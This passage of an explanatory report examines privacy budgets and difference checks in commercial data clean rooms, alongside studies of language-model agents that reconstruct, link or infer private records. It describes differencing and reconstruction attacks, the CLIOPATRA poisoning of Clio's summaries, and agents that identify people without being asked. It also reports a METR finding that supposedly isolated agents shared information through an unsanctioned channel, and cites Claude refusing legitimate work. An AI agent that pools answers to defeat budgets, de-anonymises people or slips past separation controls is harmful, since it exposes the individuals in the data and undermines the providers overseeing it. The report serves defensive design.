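With a larger budget, the refreshes do allow reconstruction. At AWS's maximum of ε = 20, and under the same assumptions, one month of Gaussian counts on random groups recovers about 77 percent of an evenly split column, and twelve months would recover more than 99 percent.

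Refreshing the budget does no harm if the provider deletes the old rows when it adds new ones, as in a table that contains only the current month's purchases. It is riskier for facts that rarely change, such as a person's home region or chronic illness, because an agent can keep asking about them whenever the table is updated. For these, a provider on AWS can leave the refresh off and also set a lifetime access budget. Snowflake lets the provider choose a daily, weekly or monthly refresh. At the default limit, a year of weekly budgets adds up to more than 12,000, and a monthly refresh at least slows the accumulation.

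Separate accounts have much the same effect as refreshes. Snowflake keeps a separate tally for each account, even when two accounts have a budget with the same name. With the sample policy, two accounts could each use 300 in the same week, giving them a combined limit of 600 if they pooled their answers. Each privacy policy also has its own budgets. If a provider protects a customer table and a purchases table with different policies, an agent can use up its budget on one table and keep querying the other, although both describe the same people. Snowflake suggests using one policy for all tables about the same kind of entity, which avoids this.

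### Google's checks for near-identical groups

Google's Ads Data Hub lets advertisers analyse Google's records of who saw and clicked on advertisements together with their own customer data. Google both operates the clean room and provides some of the data, so it sets most of the privacy rules.

According to Google's *Privacy checks*, each row of a result must cover at least 50 users, or 10 if the query concerns only clicks and conversions (purchases or other actions that follow an advertisement). The service drops rows that cover fewer users, but it can report the dropped rows as a single combined total if that total covers enough users.

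Google applies difference checks in addition to a threshold. These checks compare a new result with the querier's earlier results, and the rows within a result with one another. The service drops a row that differs from an earlier one by a single user, and drops the whole result if its total number of users is too similar to that of an earlier result. The checks consider which users are in each group, not just how many. Two groups of 1,000 users can both pass if they have nobody in common, and two groups from different campaigns can fail if they share too many users.

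This would stop the two sums that revealed Jane's salary. Whether it would stop a reconstruction depends on how much overlap Google allows. A check that blocks only near-identical groups would allow all of Dwork and Yekhanin's half-table groups.

The checks also depend on the hidden data, the same weakness that Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim found in auditors. Google warns that a query that passed earlier may later fail because the underlying data has changed slightly. A querier who sees a previously acceptable row disappear can suspect that only a few users have joined or left the group, which is a small and perhaps harmless leak.

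Advertisers who find the checks too restrictive can switch to noise. Google's *Noise injection* describes how this works:

1. The service adds up each user's contribution to an aggregate and caps unusually large or small ones.
2. It sums the capped contributions and adds random noise in proportion to the caps.
3. It computes a noisy number of users for each row and drops rows with too few, usually fewer than about 20 for views of advertisements or 10 for clicks and conversions.

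The noisy count in step 3 keeps an agent from finding the exact cutoff by halving a range.

Google switches off difference checks in noise mode and instead limits how often a querier can compute the same result. Two differently worded conditions count as the same if they select the same users. Google recommends recomputing a result no more than once or twice. A querier who exceeds the limit loses access to the dates queried.

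This stops a querier from averaging out noise by repeating the same count, but it doesn't stop linear programming, which never needs the same count twice. The better defence against that attack is Google's data access budget, which caps how many times a querier can access a given piece of data, with or without noise. Each random group uses data on about half the people in the table, so an attack that needs thousands of groups would exceed any moderate cap. Google's description of the checks doesn't state the cap.

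Google's separate clean rooms for BigQuery, its cloud database, have the usual kind of privacy budget. Google Cloud states that subscribers can't query the shared data once they have used up that budget.

### Who the vendors expect to be asking

AWS advises its customers to plan for collusion between the querier and other data providers. Snowflake, by contrast, says that data consumers "typically don't want to intentionally launch attacks" because the provider could cut off their access to data that is too valuable to lose.

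Snowflake's view is reasonable for most companies, because an advertiser that depends on a retailer's data has a lot to lose by misusing it and little use for one customer's shopping list. Google relies partly on the same incentive. Its policies forbid attempts to disaggregate totals or identify users, and it can suspend or terminate the access of anyone who breaks them.

The threat of losing access works only if the provider can detect an attack and whoever decides to carry it out cares about the consequences. Both conditions are doubtful with an AI agent. The company that runs the agent would lose its access, but the agent chooses the queries and may not take that loss into account unless told to. It may also treat combining two totals as allowed when doing so breaks a rule. For example, if a marketing manager asks which customers are most likely to buy again, the agent might subtract one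 permitted total from another to get a better answer. An argument about what consumers intend doesn't cover this case, because nobody intends an attack.

AWS's assumption covers this case because it concerns what a querier could do with the answers, whatever the motive. The assumption also fits how companies use agents, since several agents that write to the same log or report to the same manager effectively pool their answers, even if none has been told to cooperate. A provider that plans for collusion would give them a joint budget.

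A provider who expects the worst from every querier has to add more noise or allow fewer queries, so honest analysts learn less from the data. Snowflake's assumption may be good enough if an agent can run only a few approved templates and someone reviews its activity, but it is much harder to defend when an agent can write its own queries. AWS says that customers are using differential privacy to allow this, with less need to approve queries beforehand or audit them afterwards, and with partners they trust less. For those customers, the privacy budget has to provide the protection that reviewers used to provide, which is a good reason not to set ε as high as 20.

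### What FTC staff told companies in 2024

Permissive settings can also create legal risk. Staff from the FTC's Office of Technology and its Division of Privacy and Identity Protection published their post on data clean rooms on 13 November 2024, according to Technology Law's *FTC Questions Data Clean Room Privacy Promises*.

The FTC staff's main legal point was that a clean room doesn't change a company's obligations. If disclosing customers' data would be unlawful by other means, it is also unlawful through a clean room. The staff listed the agency's past data-sharing cases, including those against the health platforms BetterHelp and GoodRx for allegedly disclosing health information to advertisers.

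They also pointed to companies that had allegedly overstated what their technology did. Snapchat settled in 2014 over its disappearing messages, and Zoom settled in 2020 over the strength of its encryption. A company could face a similar complaint if it promises customers that partners can never learn anything about them as individuals, but gives those partners exact totals and unlimited queries.

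The staff worried that clean rooms can increase the amount of personal data that changes hands, because they give companies that don't trust each other a neutral place to trade. Clean rooms also create another place where data can leak. The staff gave the example of a service that doesn't require two-factor authentication, where a simple phishing attack could expose millions of people.

The post has limited legal weight. It isn't an enforcement action, and no commissioner signed it, as AdExchanger's *The FTC Thinks Data Clean Rooms May Have A Few Dusty Corners* noted. AdExchanger still advised companies to take it seriously because it showed that the agency was watching. Jeffrey Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, a consumer group that had urged the FTC to investigate, was more critical than the staff. He called clean rooms "a tactic to convince uninformed regulators" that companies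 had protected privacy and obtained consent.

The staff said that companies have to design, implement and monitor constraints. Monitoring is the hardest of the three when an agent sends the queries. Each query may comply with every setting, so a reviewer who checks queries one at a time will find nothing wrong. The reviewer would have to work out what all the answers reveal together, including answers given before the last refresh and answers sent to other accounts.

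## Experiments with language-model agents that combine query answers

A language-model agent could put a clean room's private records at risk by coding and running published mathematical methods, such as linear programming, or by finding a weakness that nobody has described. It could do either during an ordinary task, without anyone asking it for private records. Researchers have tested agents on known attacks and on whether they link records unasked, but there appears to be no published test of whether a language model can find a new weakness in a query system.

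There also appears to be no published experiment in which a language-model agent reconstructs a table from noisy counts or queries a commercial clean room. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) surveyed research on the privacy of agents that work with data in *Agents That Know Too Much*, and found no benchmark that tests an agent across databases, files, memory and other tools under one privacy policy. Such a benchmark would be broader than an attack on a clean room, so their survey doesn't prove that nobody has run the narrower test. The existing experiments test parts of the problem, mostly on data that is easier to attack.

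### Facts split across several agents

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) divided sensitive facts among several agents so that no single agent held enough to reveal one. In one example, one agent can look up customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance claims. An attacking agent questions them in turn and learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit. It concludes that he may be worried about his heart.

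The experiment used 119 scenarios, with both sensitive and harmless conclusions to draw. The attacker was always Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Patil and colleagues gave it a correct plan of attack in words, so it only had to turn each step into a question, read the answer and combine the results. They did this to estimate how much information could leak if planning were not an obstacle.

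When the defending agents also ran on Qwen3-32B and considered only their own tables, the attacker learned at least part of the secret in 68.9 percent of sensitive cases. The rate was 65.9 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29.5 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.

The two weaker defenders may have protected even less than these figures indicate. Qwen3-32B stopped 31.1 percent of the attacks, but the querying agent also failed at 31.1 percent of the harmless tasks. For Gemini, both rates were 34.1 percent. These defenders apparently couldn't distinguish attacks from harmless tasks, and many of the attacks counted as blocked may have failed for reasons unrelated to the defender. GPT-5 could distinguish them to some extent, since it stopped 70.5 percent of the attacks while 36.4 percent of the harmless tasks failed.

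The agents in this experiment answered with exact facts about individual people, which a clean room is meant to withhold. Joining three facts by customer number is also far easier than solving a thousand noisy equations.

### Matching imperfect records

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents a calculation that did involve noise. They repeated a 2008 attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. In that attack, someone who knows roughly what a subscriber watched, and when, can pick out the subscriber's record.

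For each run, Ko and colleagues drew 1,000 subscribers at random. They took between two and eight ratings from one subscriber and added noise to them. Each rating had a 50 percent chance of moving by one star, and each date moved by up to 21 days in either direction. The agent had to find that subscriber's record among the 1,000. It could open files and run code but could not search the web. The researchers gave it only general instructions to compare films, ratings, dates and overall patterns.

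With eight known ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 99.0 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 found it 97.3 percent of the time. The hand-written method from 2008 scored 98.8 percent when it allowed differences of up to 21 days. With only two known ratings, GPT-5 scored 79.2 percent, the older method 60.2 percent and Claude 53.3 percent. Claude's two-rating results varied widely between the three samples of subscribers because it often did not narrow several plausible candidates down to one.

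This experiment is the best evidence so far that an agent can carry out a known privacy attack without a ready-made program. Such an agent can probably also call a standard linear programming library, though the experiment didn't test that. The experiment also gave the agent all 1,000 records, whereas a clean room returns only totals.

The result is more directly relevant to the step after reconstruction, when an attacker who has recovered pseudonymous records still needs to attach names to them. GPT-5's success suggests that small errors in many of the recovered values would not prevent this if the attacker had a second source about the same people.

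The second source could be the open web. Ko and colleagues gave an agent running on Gemini 40 of the search histories that AOL, an internet company, released in 2006. The agent searched public pages and proposed names, and the researchers confirmed ten of them. In a similar test with 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, they confirmed one. These numbers don't show how often an agent would succeed with an ordinary person, because the researchers chose search histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests.

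### Links that nobody asked for

Ko and colleagues also built a benchmark called InferLink to find out when agents identify people unprompted. Each test has two ten-record tables with five columns in common. One table is anonymised, and exactly one person appears in both. Each pair of tables comes with three different requests. In the ordinary version, a user might ask whether customers who review more products also spend more. In the second, the user asks the agent to find anyone who appears in both tables, and in the third, to find a particular customer in the anonymised one.

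The table below shows how often the agents identified the person who appeared in both tables, out of 60 tests for each request. The second number in each cell is the result after the researchers added a privacy instruction to the agent's system prompt, the standing text that tells it how to behave.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% → 5% | 13% → 0% | 77% → 7% |
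| Find anyone in both tables | 48% → 7% | 85% → 0% | 92% → 7% |
| Find a particular customer | 72% → 20% | 85% → 2% | 98% → 3% |

Claude identified the matching pair of records in 77 percent of ordinary requests, far above the 1 percent expected from random guessing. The task design makes this rate less alarming, because Ko and colleagues made every task need both tables. An agent relating reviews to spending has a good reason to match the rows, and the only match is the person it isn't supposed to identify. But GPT-5 completed 87 percent of the ordinary tasks and identified the person in only 13 percent of them, so identifying someone was usually unnecessary.

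InferLink makes it more plausible that a marketing agent in a clean room would subtract one total from another without being told to. It doesn't measure this, because its agents could see and compare individual rows.

### Sixteen noisy answers about the same value

When each answer carries fresh noise, repeating a query gives the querier more information. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps an attacker. In the study, a patient's agent holds medical measurements and sends noisy versions to an outside service, which may ask for the same measurement several times before calculating a diagnosis. The data came from a US health survey, with 200 adult men for each of eight diagnostic formulas.

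The attack looks for the true value that makes all the noisy answers together most likely. In one version, the service repeatedly asks for a single measurement and then receives it once more for the diagnosis. The average error in the recovered value, relative to the typical size of the measurement, fell as follows:

| Extra requests | Fresh noise each time | Noise added once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 22.4% |
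| 4 | 12.3% | 22.4% |
| 8 | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 5.9% | 22.4% |

Sixteen extra requests give the attacker 17 noisy values instead of the two it gets from one extra request. Averaging independent errors should therefore improve its accuracy by a factor of about √(17/2), or 2.9, and the measured improvement was 2.8. In another version, the attacker spread its requests over all of a patient's measurements and assumed that typical values were more likely. Its average error then fell from 10.2 to 3.2 percent. (The paper's introduction gives a fall from 21.8 to 6.2 percent, which doesn't match its detailed results but is a similar improvement.)

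The right-hand column shows the defence, called RootGuard. It adds noise to each underlying measurement once, stores the noisy value and uses it for every later answer. If the service asks for the patient's body mass index, RootGuard calculates it from the stored noisy height and weight. The service could have calculated the same number itself, so it learns nothing new from the answer. Two services also learn nothing more by pooling their answers, because they receive the same noisy values.

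Diffix also gave a repeated query the same noise, but an attack using linear programming still defeated it. Diffix added new noise for each new group of people queried, so errors in different answers partly cancelled. RootGuard instead computes every answer from the same noisy values, so no combination of answers can reveal more than those values do.

The experiment used a privacy setting of ε = 0.1, which can't be compared with a clean room's budget because it limits how much the probabilities change when a measurement moves by about a thousandth of its range. For two measurements a tenth of the range apart, the same setting allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

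The attack was an ordinary statistical calculation that didn't involve a language model. Anshumaan and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.4 nano, only to play the patient's agent in a separate test of 21,600 sessions. It had to read each request, call the right noise tool and reply in words. Every session followed the protocol, and the errors in the final diagnostic scores closely matched those in the simulations. This is evidence that a small language model can operate such a defence reliably.

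### What noise added once would cost a clean room

A clean room could use the same idea by adding noise to every record before it answers any query. Suppose it holds a yes/no value for each person. Randomised response with ε = 1 would keep each value with 73 percent probability and flip it otherwise. The service could then answer any number of counting queries from the altered table, correcting each count for the expected number of flips. An agent that reconstructed the table perfectly would recover only the altered values, about 27 percent of which would be wrong.

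Adding noise once, to the table itself, causes a large error in every count. For a count over the whole table, the error would have a standard deviation of about 96, compared with 1.4 for a single count with fresh Laplace noise at the same ε. But fresh noise has to grow with the number of queries. With Gaussian noise and a δ of one in a million, a budget of ε = 1 allows about 320 counts with a standard deviation of 96. A provider that expects fewer whole-table counts than that can give more accurate answers with fresh noise and a strict budget. Adding noise once is more attractive when many agents will send many queries, or when they mostly ask about small groups. For a group of 100 people, the error from the altered table would be only about 10.

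The provider must also keep the same altered value for as long as a person's true value stays the same. If it redid the alterations every month, an agent could compare the versions and average out the flips, much as the medical service averaged its answers.

### Attacks on summaries written by a language model

Some systems use a language model to produce the aggregates. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, summarises how people use AI assistants without showing analysts the conversations. To protect privacy, such systems remove personal details, group similar chats, report only on groups and have a language model check the results for private information.

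In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked Clio by adding specially written chats to its data, which caused it to reveal information from a target's chat in its summaries. The targets were artificial medical chats, and the attack extracted the medical history in up to 65 percent of cases. Its precision was close to 100 percent, so the answers it gave were almost always right. This makes it more dangerous than an attack that is right 65 percent of the time but leaves the attacker unable to tell which answers are correct.

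The attack relies on putting records into the data, which a query limit does not prevent. A clean room could have a related problem if a querier can open accounts with the data provider. Nine invented customers and Jane would meet a minimum aggregation threshold of ten. If the querier knows what the invented customers bought, the group's total reveals what Jane bought. Differential privacy would still protect her, because its guarantee holds even if the querier knows everyone else's record.

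People designed the attack on Clio, and language models were among its targets. QueryCheetah finds attacks automatically, without using a language model. Both are evidence that query systems have undiscovered weaknesses, but neither shows how good language-model agents would be at finding them.

### Can a language model review the query history?

A clean room could use a language model to read the earlier queries and refuse a new one that would complete an attack. *SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of judgement on databases that accept questions in ordinary language. The models read scripted conversations, which averaged about two questions each, and decided whether answering the last question would break a stated privacy rule, but they didn't carry out any attacks themselves.

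One type of attack in the test is a form of differencing. Suppose the rule protects the names and ID numbers of students with learning disabilities. The querier asks for the number of these students and the sum of their ID numbers, and learns that there are three students with a total of 30. It then asks for the average ID number of the group without its lowest-scoring member, and gets 6.5. The two remaining ID numbers must add up to 13, so the excluded student's ID number is 17.

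OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised 50.0 percent of the attacks of this type, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, 46.7 percent, and the larger version of Meta's Llama 3 6.7 percent. GPT-4o recognised 92.0 percent of the attacks in which the querier asked for a list of all students and then for those without a disability. That attack needs no arithmetic. When the querier put unrelated questions between the harmful ones, GPT-4o's success rate was 41.7 percent.

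Liu and colleagues then trained the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 28,883 generated conversations. Before training, the model flagged 53.3 percent of the arithmetic attacks but also 42.7 percent of the harmless conversations, which is little better than guessing. After training, it flagged 80.0 percent of these attacks and wrongly refused 15.7 percent of the harmless conversations.

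The improvement is probably due partly to the test, because the same process generated the training and test conversations and used the same types of attack. On SecureSQL, an older benchmark that some of the same researchers helped build, the model's overall accuracy rose only from 54.9 to 64.4 percent. Newer models than those in the study may well do better. But most of the methods became less accurate as the number of questions grew. These conversations contained only a few questions, whereas the simulated attack on 100 records in Diffix took 1,150 queries to reach 95 percent accuracy.

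Like a simulatable auditor, this type of reviewer decides without seeing the hidden data, so its refusals can't reveal what the data contains.

Liu and colleagues also compared their method with differential privacy, which they scored at zero accuracy because they required answers to match the true result exactly. A count of 5,001 instead of 5,000 would be marked wrong. When the database query was correct, they measured an average error of only about one at ε = 1, which most analysts could accept.

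### Sharing histories among defenders

Patil and colleagues tested history reviews against an actual attacker, although the attacker had a ready-made plan. The table compares the information and methods available to the defending agents. The first number in each cell is the percentage of attacks that revealed nothing, and the second is the percentage of harmless tasks that succeeded.

| What the defending agents use | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
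|---|---|---|---|
| Own table only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Also a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Also their own query history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Also an estimate of what the querier knows | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| List, own history and repeated votes by one agent | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
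| List, shared histories and a vote by all agents | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

Giving an agent its own query history substantially helped only GPT-5. Qwen3-32B blocked slightly fewer attacks with the history than without it, so a log is not enough if the reviewer doesn't understand what the entries reveal when combined. Asking the agents to estimate what the querier already knew helped the two weaker models much more, but they then refused more harmless requests.

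In the last row, the agents pool their histories and a single vote against a query blocks it. GPT-5 blocked more attacks with only its own history, so pooling didn't always stop the most attacks. For the two weaker models, the main benefit of pooling was combining a high blocking rate with more successful harmless tasks. The experiment changed the voting method at the same time, so it can't show how much of this came from sharing histories.

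Even with pooled histories, 10 to 14 percent of the attacks revealed something. Patil and colleagues didn't test repeated attempts with different wording. If each attempt had an independent 12 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 72 percent of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, and a good reviewer might become suspicious after the first few, but an agent can make many attempts with little effort.

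The defenders in this experiment had a list of sensitive combinations to look for. A clean room's operator can't easily write such a list for counting queries. When each query covers half the table and the answers are noisy, no small set of queries reveals anyone's value, so the reviewer has to judge how much thousands of answers reveal together. A privacy budget does this with simple arithmetic, without guessing the querier's intentions. A language model is more useful for catching attacks that depend on the meaning of the data, such as inferring an illness from a combination of purchases.

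### One budget for agents that may communicate

Privacy losses add up when agents pool their answers, so separate budgets, such as those Snowflake tracks for each account, work as intended only if queriers don't share answers. Query caps have the same weakness. If each agent is limited to 100 queries, 12 agents can run the 1,150 queries of the Diffix simulation by sending at most 96 each. They don't have to coordinate during the attack, since the list of queries is fixed and they can combine the answers at the end.

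METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had shared information through an unsanctioned channel. A data provider therefore can't safely assume that agents will stay separate just because their operator intended it. Agents may also pool answers through memory. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that what an agent writes to its memory in one session can surface in another, for a different user. An agent with a lasting memory can also combine answers from before and after a budget refresh.

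A single budget per table, shared by all agents, would account for pooled answers, but none of these experiments tested this with language-model agents. The evidence for a shared budget is mathematical and applies to any kind of querier, so a test would mainly show whether a particular service counts every query correctly and how quickly busy agents use up the budget.

Lahjouji and Colaco favour another defence, information-flow control, in which software labels each piece of data and keeps the label when an agent combines that data with something else. A rule could then stop an agent from sending a labelled total to another agent or saving it in shared memory. In their comparison of defences, they judged this the only one that addressed both leaks from combined answers and inferences across sessions, but the comparison did not measure success rates. The software has to run where the agents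 run, usually on the querier's computers, so a data provider would have to trust the querier to install it.

The same applies to privacy instructions in an agent's system prompt. They worked well in InferLink, and for ordinary analysis they reduced Claude's task completion only from 97 to 92 percent. When the request named a particular customer, it fell from 99 to 45 percent because Claude also refused legitimate work. Such instructions could help an honest company whose agent might otherwise identify customers by accident. But they give a data provider little protection unless the vendor runs the agent and controls its instructions, because otherwise the querier can rewrite the prompt.
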